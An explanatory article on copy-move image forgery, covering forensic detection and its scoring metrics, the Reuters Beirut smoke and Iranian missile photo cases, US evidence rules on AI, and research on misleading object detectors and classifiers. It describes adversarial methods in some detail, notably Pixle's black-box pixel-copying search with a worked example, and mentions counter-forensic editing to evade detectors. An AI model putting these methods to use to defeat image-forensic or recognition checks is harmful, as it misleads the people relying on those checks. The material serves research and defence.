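# Copy-move forgery: how copied image regions deceive AI vision systems and forensic detectors

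## Copy-move forgery and the two kinds of system it can deceive

A copy-move forgery is an image in which someone has copied one region and pasted it elsewhere in the same image. The copied area is the source region, and the area it covers is the target region. Christlein, Riess and colleagues (2012) note in *An Evaluation of Popular Copy-Move Forgery Detection Approaches* that forgers usually want either to hide something or to emphasise it. Fridrich gives an example of hiding in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, where pieces of house siding copied from the background cover a girl in the middle of a snapshot. Copying can also emphasise something, as when an organiser makes a rally look fuller by copying a block of demonstrators into a bare patch of the square.

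A forger can make a copy-move forgery with any ordinary image editor, and often rotates or resizes the copy so that it fits its new surroundings. More recently, neural networks have automated the work. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MSN*, used networks that generate or rework images to build a collection of 21,000 copy-move forgeries, and found that almost all existing detectors did worse on them than on forgeries made by hand.

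Splicing and inpainting look similar to copy-move forgery but differ in where the new pixels come from. Splicing pastes in content from a different image, while inpainting fills a region with content that an algorithm or a generative model produces. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a review of the field, separates the three this way, though copy-move and inpainting can overlap. Some older inpainting algorithms cover an object with patches of the surrounding background, so a search for duplicated regions also detects some of their output. A generative model that produces new texture may leave no source region to find.

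Adversarial noise is less closely related to copy-move forgery. It is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a particular model give a wrong output, and people usually don't notice it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the resulting image an adversarial example, which stays close to the original by some measure of distance but alters the model's prediction. A copy-move forgery instead changes a limited area a great deal (about 10% of the pixels in the test images that Christlein and colleagues made), and it changes what a person sees. A forger can do both, first cloning a region and then adding noise to deceive software that might find the clone.

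### Traces in the pasted pixels

An analyst who suspects a splice looks for content from another image. Cameras differ in sensor noise, in how they fill in missing colour and in how they compress files, and two scenes rarely share the same light. A copy-move forgery avoids most of these differences because the source and target come from one exposure. Christlein and colleagues point out that colour temperature, illumination and noise should therefore match between the pasted area and its surroundings. This leaves few differences to detect for tests that compare one part of an image with the rest.

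A region copied within one image leaves few inconsistencies, but it can leave some, because certain traces depend on where in the frame a pixel sits. The clearest case is JPEG compression, which processes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. A copied region carries its part of the grid with it, and this lines up with the surrounding grid only if the forger happened to move the region by a multiple of eight pixels both across and down. Nikoukhah, Anger and colleagues (2019), in *JPEG Grid Detection based on the Number of DCT Zeros*, put the chance of a mismatch at 63 in 64, and this applies to a copy within one image as well as to a splice.

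The same reasoning applies to colour. Most sensors record a single colour at each pixel, in a repeating 2 × 2 pattern, and the camera interpolates the other two. According to *Reliable Demosaicing Detection for Image Forensics* (Bammey, Grompone von Gioi and Morel, 2019), a pasted region has a three in four chance of being misaligned with that pattern. The sensor's pixels also differ very slightly in sensitivity, and the differences form a fixed pattern that works like a fingerprint. Siding copied from the left of the frame to the middle keeps the sensitivity pattern of the left. Fridrich used this to locate the covered girl even after saving the forgery as a JPEG at quality 75, and again after shrinking it to 60% of its size.

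Even when a copied region comes from the same camera and file as its surroundings, its changed position can leave traces that expose the forgery, but these are hard to rely on in practice. Fridrich's test needs the camera itself or other pictures known to come from it, around twenty in favourable cases. The compression traces need a file that nobody has processed since the forgery. In Verdoliva's demonstration, methods based on JPEG artefacts correctly outlined a copy-move forgery but failed badly after light recompression or a 10% reduction in image size, which is roughly what social networks do to every upload. She found searches for duplicated content more reliable under such processing.

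The main evidence of a copy-move forgery is the duplication itself, because two areas of one photograph match more closely than they should. Detectors look for it by describing many small parts of the image in numbers and comparing the descriptions. The forger's changes to the copied region can leave more evidence. Rotating or resizing it makes the software compute new pixel values from old ones, which leaves periodic correlations, and softening its edge leaves a blur that does not match the surroundings. The forger therefore has to choose between pasting an exact duplicate, which has no traces of resizing, and transforming it, which makes the match harder to find but leaves other traces.

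Duplication is also weaker evidence of forgery than it seems, because many real scenes contain repeated objects, such as windows, roof tiles or bottles on a shelf. *Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection* (2026) tests this directly. Its detector gave copy-move forgeries an average score of 0.765, untouched images with little repetition −0.181, and untouched images with a lot of repetition 0.454. The repetitive untouched images therefore scored closer to the forgeries than to the other untouched images. Repetition won't always cause a false alarm, but an analyst should have more evidence than a high score before accusing anyone.

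### Recognition models and forensic detectors

Two quite different kinds of software may process a forged image, and "deceiving AI" means something different for each.

A recognition model labels what an image shows, either as a classifier that assigns one label to the whole picture or as an object detector that draws a box around each car or person. An object detector that counts everyone in the padded rally photo, including the cloned demonstrators, is correct about what the image shows, but its count is wrong for the event. The photo is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and the software repeats the error just as a human reader would. Researchers who study attacks on recognition models normally count an attack as successful only if the output is wrong about the image as a person sees it. For example, an attack succeeds if a pasted patch changes the classifier's label to "cat" while a dog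 remains plainly visible. The usual measure is the share of images on which the output changes, or the fall in the model's accuracy.

A forensic detector classifies an image as authentic or altered, and a localiser also marks the altered pixels. The forger succeeds if the detector classifies the forged image as authentic or the localiser marks the wrong area. False alarms on genuine photographs also matter, because they help anyone who wants to discredit those photographs.

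An edit that deceives a vision system won't necessarily deceive a forensic detector, and vice versa. The siding copied over the girl would prevent an object detector from finding her, but a test of the sensor's fingerprint easily detected the edit. Adversarial noise may change a classifier's label while leaving the scene as the camera recorded it.

In forensic papers, "copy-move attack" usually means the forgery itself, which is an attack on the integrity of the picture. The term has been used this way since Fridrich, Soukal and Lukáš (2003), one of the first papers on detecting such forgeries. *Hybrid framework for image forgery detection and robustness against adversarial attacks* uses "copy-move attacks" for the forgeries in its test data and "adversarial attacks" for attempts to mislead the detector. Papers on fooling recognition models seldom use the term "copy-move", even when the method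 amounts to moving pieces of an image around.

Attacks on a model also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to submit images and read the outputs. Many black-box attackers build or borrow a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge, and hope the result also works on the real target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

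NIST studies white-box attacks because they show the worst case. They are much less informative about what an attacker who can only upload images could do. A plain copy-move forgery falls outside this scale of attacker knowledge, because someone who clones siding over a girl in a photo need not know that forensic detectors exist. Knowledge of detectors begins to matter in counter-forensics, when the forger alters the image a second time so that detectors miss or misread the evidence.

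### How researchers score a detector

Most results for localisers compare two masks, the true one and the predicted one. Call the correctly marked pixels true positives (TP), the wrongly marked ones false positives (FP) and the altered pixels that the localiser missed false negatives (FN). Four measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

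Precision is the share of marked pixels that are altered, and recall is the share of altered pixels that the localiser marked. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of the predicted and true masks by the total area they cover.

Suppose the true mask has 1,000 pixels and the localiser marks 800, of which 600 are correct. Then TP is 600, FP is 200 and FN is 400. Precision is 600/800 = 0.75, recall is 600/1,000 = 0.60, F1 is 0.67 and IoU is 600/1,200 = 0.50. The same mask can therefore look better or worse depending on which metric a paper reports.

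Many copy-move forgery detectors find both matching regions without establishing which is the original. A localiser that perfectly outlined two equal-sized regions would have a precision of only 0.5 if the true mask contained only the pasted one.

These four measures require a yes or no for every pixel, but a neural localiser usually gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1. Researchers convert these scores to yes or no using a threshold, commonly 0.5. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) defines it as the area under the curve produced by plotting the true positive rate (recall) against the false positive rate (the share of unaltered pixels wrongly marked) as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. The AUC is 1 if every altered pixel scores higher than every unaltered one, and guessing gives 0.5.

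AUC can overstate a localiser's performance when the altered region is small. If the 1,000-pixel mask is in an image of a million pixels, and the localiser marks 600 pixels correctly and 10,000 wrongly, the false positive rate is only 1%, but precision is under 6%. *IMDL-BenCo* (2024), a benchmark of manipulation localisers, calls AUC overoptimistic for this task and prefers F1. It also prefers F1 to IoU because, it says, IoU works poorly on small regions. That reason is hard to follow, since neither measure counts correctly ignored pixels, and for a single mask IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so the two always rank a pair of predictions in the same order.

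Which model is better can still depend on the measure. *OCBI* (2026) reports a new localiser that raised average F1 over five datasets by 0.43 percentage points against its baseline but lowered average AUC by 0.08. It drew slightly better masks at the fixed threshold but ranked pixels slightly worse overall.

The first thing to check when comparing F1 scores from two papers is how each one averages them. *DINO-FIL* (2026) computes F1 for each image and then takes the mean, so every image counts equally. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) pools the pixels of the whole dataset before computing F1. If a localiser perfectly outlines a copied region of 10,000 pixels in one forgery and completely misses a region of 100 pixels in another, the mean of the two F1 scores is 0.5, but the pooled F1 is above 0.99.

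Pixel scores can also miss a detector's errors on authentic images. Recall is undefined when an image has no altered pixels, and researchers often leave such images out of the calculation. *DINO-FIL* therefore reports false alarms on authentic images separately, and counts an image as correctly cleared only if no pixel exceeds the threshold.

Image-level scores, where the detector returns one verdict per picture, fill that gap, but a detector can flag a forged image because of the wrong region. Christlein and colleagues scored fifteen methods by image and by pixel, and the rankings differed. SIFT, which matches distinctive points, had a higher F1 score than SVD, which compares small blocks, on whole images (83.5% against 81.4%) but a much lower one on pixels (63.1% against 83.7%).

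Precision also depends on the proportion of images that are forged. That image-level test used 48 forged images and 48 originals, with no noise, rotation or recompression to make detection harder. One of the better methods caught every forgery with a precision of 92.3%, which means it also flagged four of the 48 originals. If a picture desk ran the same method on 10,000 photographs, 100 of them forged, and the error rates held, it would flag all 100 forgeries and about 825 genuine pictures, and precision would drop to 11%.

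## Cloned regions in news photographs and court evidence

Bloggers spotted two well-known copy-move forgeries by eye after professional picture desks had let them through. One exaggerated the smoke over a bombed city, and the other added a missile to a photograph of a weapons test.

### The Beirut smoke photograph, 2006

On 5 August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, Reuters distributed a photograph of smoke over the suburbs of Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer who had worked for Reuters since 1993, had cloned parts of the smoke so that there appeared to be more of it.

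Charles Johnson, who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, posted about the picture the same day. The New York Sun's *Reuters Yanks Doctored Photograph* quotes him on the "repeating patterns in the smoke" and on what he took to be cloned buildings. The smoke was better evidence than the buildings, because turbulent smoke practically never forms the same billow twice, while many buildings in a city look alike. A Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*. By then the picture was on news websites, and Science News' *Computing photographic forgeries* says it appeared in newspapers around the world.

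Reuters withdrew the photograph, suspended Hajj and sent out a replacement showing the same scene. In an advisory to editors, reproduced in Ynet's *Reuters admits altering Beirut photo*, the agency admitted that "photo editing software was improperly used on this image". It then checked his other work and found a second altered picture, of an Israeli F-16 over southern Lebanon, in which one flare had become three. Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006) reported that Reuters removed all 920 of his photographs from its database. Reuters also said, in a statement reposted in The Sanity Ranch's *Reuters pulls all Adnan Hajj pics* (2006), that the most senior editor on its pictures desk would review every photograph from the region before it went to subscribers.

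The air raid and the fires were real, but the copied smoke made the destruction look greater, because readers who can't see the ground judge the damage partly by the smoke. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reuters takes a hit in the war* (2006) said the damage was made to look "twice as bad" as it was, though this was a journalist's impression and nobody measured it.

### The Iranian missile photograph, 2008

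On 9 July 2008, Sepah News, the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, posted a photograph of four missiles rising together from a desert. Agence France-Presse (AFP) took it from the site and distributed it. The photograph appeared on the front pages of the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, and on the websites of the BBC, MSNBC and the *New York Times*, according to a *New York Times* report reposted in NIAC's *IRGC photoshops missile picture*.

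Only three missiles had taken off. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Missile Launcher Vanishes* identifies the second from the right as the fake, assembled from pieces of the others. The *New York Times* published an illustration circling two large sections that appeared to closely replicate other parts of the picture; the photography site Luminous-Lint keeps a copy of the illustration. Little Green Footballs was again quick to notice, and called the picture a fake the day it appeared, according to the Bronx Documentary Center.

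This time there was also independent evidence. Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?* described an almost identical photograph, released by the Associated Press, in which a vehicle with its missile still on its back stood where the extra missile should have been. Lang (2008), in *Newspapers worldwide issuing "corrections"*, added that video shot from the same angle also showed three launches. AFP withdrew the picture the next day. The National's *Iran missile success in doubt* quotes AFP's explanation that the missile had "apparently been added in digital retouch to cover a grounded missile". Sepah replaced the image with a three-missile version and gave no reason.

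The pasted region made three launches look like four and hid an apparent failure. Those counts cover only the moment shown. Associated Press' *Iran's photo of missile launches was doctored, defense analyst says* reports that the manoeuvres involved nine test firings. A reader who believed the picture would have miscounted the salvo and, perhaps more seriously, overestimated how reliable the missiles were.

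### Authenticating a photograph in court

In US federal courts, a party that offers a photograph as evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence to support a finding that the photograph is what the party says it is. The judge decides whether a jury could reasonably reach that finding, and the jury then decides how much to believe. Testimony from a witness who knows the scene is usually enough.

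Such a witness offers little protection against a copy-move forgery. A resident who had watched the fires in Beirut could have honestly recognised the place and the smoke in Hajj's picture, because nearly everything in it was real. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. A draft note in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) acknowledges more generally that a person with knowledge may well think a fabricated item is genuine.

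Rule 902 treats newspapers as self-authenticating, so a lawyer could have offered the *Los Angeles Times* of 10 July 2008 without calling a witness to authenticate it. That would have proved that the page came from the newspaper, but not how many missiles were launched.

A party that suspects copying can call a forensic examiner, who, with a good enough file, can say that two areas match more closely than the scene explains. If one area also doesn't fit the surrounding compression grid or sensor pattern, the examiner may be able to say which is the copy. This is evidence that someone edited the picture after the camera took it, but the match alone doesn't show who edited it or why. Hajj denied any deliberate manipulation and said he had been trying to remove dust marks, which retouchers routinely do with cloning tools. The repeated smoke alone doesn't refute him. The amount of smoke he added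 and the second altered picture count against him, but neither point comes from pixel analysis. Duplicated figures in scientific papers raise the same question of error or intent.

The examiner usually can't recover what lay under the target region. Someone with only the four-missile picture could have shown that parts of it were repeated, but not that there was a launcher underneath. Finding no repeated regions is even weaker evidence, because a forger may have pasted in material from another photograph.

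Expert testimony must also satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The last requirement is important for software that looks for copied regions, because good results on untouched camera files do not reliably predict how well the software will work on a screenshot from a messaging app.

### US proposals on AI and evidence

Furman's committee has two proposals on AI, and neither was close to taking effect by late 2026.

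Proposed Rule 707 would apply to the output of AI systems when no expert explains the method. For example, if a technician who had only run a localiser showed the jury its map of suspicious pixels, the party offering the map would have to meet the reliability requirements that Rule 702 sets for experts. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it after mixed responses. The new version would ordinarily require an expert, with exceptions for other convincing proof such as validation tests. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

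Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence sufficient to support that finding. If it did so, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The committee has never published the draft for comment and intends to keep it ready in case it decides courts need it.

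The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, which it defines as a computer system that emulates its input data to create synthetic content. A region copied by hand with a cloning tool would therefore fall outside the rule, and the Beirut photograph would only have to meet the ordinary low standard. A similar forgery made by a generative network would have to meet the higher standard if the challenger could show that AI had made it, but it may not be possible to tell from a duplicated region which tool the forger used. The committee has asked for advice on whether to cover all AI, but even that would leave out copying by hand.

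The committee's main reason for waiting is that few courts have reported the problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 15 of the 931 who replied said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary on the committee's papers, Brinsa (2026) objects that this figure includes only the fakes that someone noticed and contested. The objection is fair, though it doesn't establish how many went unnoticed.

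The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### Forgeries accepted as real

A forged picture can give people false beliefs about an event they already know. Nautilus' *Fake images are getting harder and harder to detect* describes a 2007 experiment in which participants saw either original or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or a 2003 protest in Rome. Those who saw the doctored versions remembered the Beijing protests as larger and the Rome protest as more violent. They also said they would be less likely to join a protest in future, though the experiment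 didn't test what they would actually do. Their memory errors resemble those in the news cases, where people misjudged the scale of a real event.

A correction may not undo the effect of a manipulated picture. Arms Control Wonk's *Errol Morris on Shahab Images* (2008) quotes the film-maker Errol Morris, who thought the row over the Iranian missile picture had drawn more attention than ever to Iran's military power. He asked whether people would remember the manipulation or the missiles.

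Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a person was indicted based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. The government later had the case dismissed. The fabrication became public only at the informant's sentencing hearing, for obstructing justice. Whether AI produced the material is unknown, and the public record gives no sign that a forensic examination exposed it.

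### Real images dismissed as forged

Once people know that pictures are easy to fake, someone incriminated by a genuine picture can claim it is fake. Lawyers and researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. An attacker can go further and alter a real image so that a detector flags it as forged.

Furman's report cites two American cases. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court reversed the judgment for the defendant. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes a similar Canadian case, *R. v. Medow* (2025),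 in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

These cases are better evidence that lawyers and defendants try the argument than that it works. Judges rejected it each time, although in *Lee* the jury had already heard it. Outside court, no judge requires the accuser to give a reason.

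Exposing a forgery can also lead to the removal of genuine pictures. Reuters removed all 920 of Hajj's photographs after establishing that two had been altered. The precaution was reasonable because the agency could no longer vouch for him, but it also took down any genuine photographs among the other 918.

If courts demanded strong proof of authenticity for every photograph, they would stop more forgeries, but they would also exclude genuine pictures from people who no longer have the original file. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) guards against this by requiring a challenger to produce evidence. Brinsa worries that the second step would favor whoever holds the records of how a file was created. A bystander with a compressed copy from a group chat may have very few of these records.

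### Verification in 2026

Visual investigators, who reconstruct events from photographs, video and satellite images, reported in 2026 that their work was getting harder. Hany Farid, a professor who has built forensic tools for decades, said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created.

In an interview for Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in verification, said that the hardest images to spot are photographs that are 99% real, in which someone has changed a detail such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. This kind of edit is close to copy-move forgery. He thinks that software and old-fashioned detective work will each probably fail if used alone. Imogen Piper of the *Washington Post* worried less about exposing synthetic images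 than about "how we prove to people that something is real". Signed photographs, which carry a record of their origin, are one attempt to provide that proof.

Malachy Browne of the *New York Times* stressed the need for original footage, because copies with altered frame rates can hide a detonation. He cited the 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, where newsrooms reached different conclusions from the same material. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less footage was available from Iran and Gaza than from Syria and Ukraine, which gave her fewer chances to check one recording against another. The fourth Iranian missile was exposed as fake within a day largely because another photograph of the same launch existed.

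## Misleading recognition models with an image's own objects and pixels

The Beirut and Iranian forgeries misled people about events. Copying can also make a recognition model miss or mislabel things that any viewer would recognise. Researchers have produced such errors either by pasting a whole object in plain view, without trying to find the most damaging position, or by overwriting a few pixels chosen by trial and error to mislead a particular classifier.

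### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a photograph of a living room from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with an outline of each labelled object. They then ran an object detector with the elephant in different positions. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its results for other objects changed too, including objects that the elephant didn't overlap. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

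Because this example looked contrived, the researchers also generated others at random. They picked two photographs and copied an object from one into the other, taking only the pixels inside its outline. They pasted it at positions 10 pixels apart across the whole frame, which gave about a thousand test images for a typical pair. They left out objects too large to move far or too small to recognise without their surroundings. When they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs, even the strongest of their five detectors labelled one partly hidden hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, it labelled another hot dog as a teddy bear.

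All of these edits are splices, and a detector may never have been trained on a picture with both an elephant and a bookshelf. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought it might be too much to expect a network to cope with such combinations, though people manage it. They therefore tested the strongest detector on four randomly picked images, copying an object to another place in the same image, and it made similar errors. It labelled a copied cow's foot near a television as a remote control. It labelled the bottom of a copied plant, partly hidden and close to someone's hand, as a handbag in one version and a cup in another.

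This is the part of the experiment that concerns copy-move forgery, and its evidence is thin. The results are pictures showing positions where new detections appeared, with no count of the positions where nothing went wrong. They show that copying within an image can cause these errors in one of the best detectors of 2018, but not how often.

The statistics come from transplants over 29 images, with the pasted object moving 5 pixels at a time. At each position, Rosenfeld and colleagues paired the boxes that the detector drew on the edited image with those it had drawn on the original. Two boxes could pair up only if they had the same label, and each pair earned a score between 0 and 1 for how well the boxes overlapped. They then calculated

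$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the overlap scores}}{\max(\text{boxes after the edit} - 1,\ \text{boxes before the edit})}$$

Subtracting one allows for the pasted object. A position counted as affected if $S$ fell below a chosen threshold. Suppose the detector originally found four objects and, after the edit, drew three of their boxes exactly as before but missed the fourth object. Then $S$ is 0.75, so the position counts as affected at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.5. The 0.5 threshold therefore ignores many errors that a user would care about, while 0.99 counts boxes that shifted by only a pixel or two.

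| Positions counted | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| No object more than 20% covered | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered at all | 4.5% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the pasted object changed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of positions, and at 4.5% when it covered none of them. Most of the disruption therefore came from covering other objects. The remaining 4.5% is harder to explain because every original object was still fully visible. When the researchers allowed boxes with different labels to match, the 20.6% fell only to 15.9%, so most of the affected positions involved boxes that had moved, vanished or appeared, not just changed labels.

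### How a pasted object affects its neighbours

Occlusion is the simplest cause. An object that is half hidden offers the detector less evidence, and detectors have long struggled with this.

Occlusion can also have indirect effects through non-maximum suppression. Many detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and this step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much. For example, a high-scoring box around a chair may suppress a weaker box labelled "couch". If a pasted object hides part of the chair and lowers its score, the couch box may survive and in turn suppress a third box that overlaps it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chain reactions could affect objects some distance away.

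Their main explanation is feature interference. A detector classifies an object partly from pixels that don't belong to it. It first computes a grid of features, each of which depends on a wide area of the image, and then pools the features inside a rectangle around the object. The rectangle includes background and parts of neighbouring objects, and its features also depend on pixels outside it.

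They demonstrated this with a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". They believe that feature interference is perhaps the root cause of most of the errors, and that occlusion and context are special cases of it. This example shows that the mechanism exists, but a single picture can't show that it explains most of the errors, and large black areas are themselves unusual input.

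Context is the other possible explanation. Detectors learn which objects tend to appear together, so a model may identify an object partly by the objects around it. The remote control near the television looks like an error of this kind. The cut-out's hard edges may also matter, since they differ from the edges in ordinary photographs.

An object copied within one image should pose less of a context problem than an elephant placed in a living room, because it already belongs to the scene. Occlusion, suppression and feature interference apply just as much.

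### Object detectors in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no 2025 or 2026 test that copies objects within an image and counts the resulting errors. The closest is *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which moves one object at a time to another place in its own photograph and fills the hole with an inpainting network. A copy-move forgery, by contrast, leaves the original object in place.

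The researchers ran five detectors, including recent ones such as YOLO26M and RF-DETR, and measured average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall across confidence levels. They divided AP on the edited images by AP on the untouched ones, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. Moving an object gave a mean ratio of 0.94, though one detector did slightly better than before. The ratio was 0.57 when the object was rotated in place, 0.81 when it was shrunk and 1.05 when it was enlarged. These results suggest that a detector is more likely to miss a transformed copy than an exact one, and forgers often rotate or resize their copies.

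The five detectors usually failed by drawing no box, and seldom by giving the wrong label. Zlotnikov and colleagues computed these scores only on the object they had edited, so their results show whether a detector can find an elephant in different places, but not whether the elephant causes it to miss other objects, such as the cup.

Other recent work has measured how far recognition depends on an object's company. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, scored pairs of object categories by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

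$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\left[\,p(a,b)\,/\,p(a)\,p(b)\,\right]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

$p(a)$ is the share of images that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. If toasters and microwaves each appeared in 10% of images, they would appear together in 1% by chance, which gives a score of 0. If they appeared together in 5%, the score would be about 0.54. Scores range from −1, for things that never occur together, to 1, for things that always do.

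The researchers then compared results on real COCO photographs in which an object appeared with typical partners with results on photographs in which it appeared with atypical ones. Every model did worse with atypical partners, by between 5.4 percentage points for a large object detector and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. More training data did not help in the one comparison they drew between similar models. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, had a smaller gap (9.5 points) than OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion.

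Photographs with unusual combinations of objects might be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated scenes with controlled layouts, including some with pairs of objects that never occur together in the COCO training images. People asked to list what they could identify named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes with these unusual pairs. A fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a recent image model from Meta, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Current models therefore still have a weakness similar to the one found with the elephant.

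That weakness matters more for splicing than for copy-move forgery, because a copied cow stays in a scene that already had a cow. A forger could still exploit it by copying part of the image over useful context. For example, cloning grass over a frisbee might make a dog in the same image harder to detect, since frisbees often appear with dogs, but neither study tried this.

### Pixle, a search through the image's own pixels

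*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) attacks image classifiers by copying a few pixels from one part of an image onto others. The attack is black-box and uses only the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The aim is to lower that probability until another label ranks first.

Pixle does this by random search. It picks a small patch at random and copies each of its pixels to a random position in the image, then queries the classifier for the probability of the correct label. Each round makes up to 50 such trials from the same image, and the next round starts from the result that lowered the probability most. The search stops as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong, or after 100 rounds.

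Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a 0.90 probability of "dog", and each round of the attack has three trials that copy one pixel each. Copying a pixel of grass onto the dog's ear lowers the probability to 0.86, copying a pixel of the collar onto the sky raises it to 0.91, and copying a pixel of the nose onto the lawn lowers it to 0.71. Pixle keeps the last change, which lowers the probability most, and discards the others. In the second round, the first trial gives 0.73. The next gives 0.44 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat", so the attack succeeds with two pixels changed after six queries, including one on the original picture. The attack works without any explanation of why a dark pixel on the lawn affects the classification.

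The main experiments used patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so each round could change up to nine pixels. Pomponi and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes, TinyImageNet has somewhat larger images, and ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Model | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean pixels changed |
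|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet | 100% | 119 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 100% | 80 | 20.1 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 99.6% | 310 | 59.0 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG16 | 100% | 87 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 98.0% | 341 | 155.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 99.0% | 519 | 98.5 |

An earlier attack, OnePixel, here changed five pixels to colours it selected. It succeeded on only 47.7% of the ImageNet pictures with ResNet50 and used about 5,100 queries. The comparison somewhat favours Pixle, which changed thirty times as many pixels. But with single-pixel patches, Pixle still succeeded on 94.5% of those pictures, changing 28.9 pixels on average and using 1,417 queries. Larger patches need fewer queries but alter more pixels.

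The number of changed pixels varied widely around these averages. In one ImageNet picture, overwriting a single pixel changed the model's label from indigo bunting, a small blue bird, to vase, while other pictures needed hundreds of changes. Pomponi and colleagues describe the difference as negligible to the human eye, but they report no test with people. Their description is more convincing for ImageNet, where 156 pixels are about 0.3% of a standard 224 × 224 input, than for CIFAR-10, where 27 pixels are 2.6% of the image.

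Newer tests of Pixle have mostly used small models. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, ran it on four lightweight networks, each trained on two sets of handwritten characters. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of images in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, which used SqueezeNet, it succeeded on only 11%. Plain random noise fooled the same network on 92% of the same characters, so SqueezeNet was not robust in general, and El Khayati and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Noise also succeeded at least half the time in every other case, so these networks were easy targets.

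Pixle's effectiveness against large current models is less clear. Many of these are transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them together, and this might dilute the effect of one odd pixel. According to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), nobody has systematically compared transformers with convolutional networks, the older design that Pixle attacked, under identical one-pixel attacks. Transformers are not immune to pixel-by-pixel attacks, though. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported very high success rates against both designs with a black-box method that alters pixels one at a time, although its changes aren't limited to colours already in the picture.

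### Visible and nearly invisible copying

A person immediately notices the elephant added to the living room. The edit changes what the picture shows, and the detector misses the elephant or misidentifies the furniture around it. After Pixle, the classifier's label changes, but a person would still call the picture a dog on a lawn.

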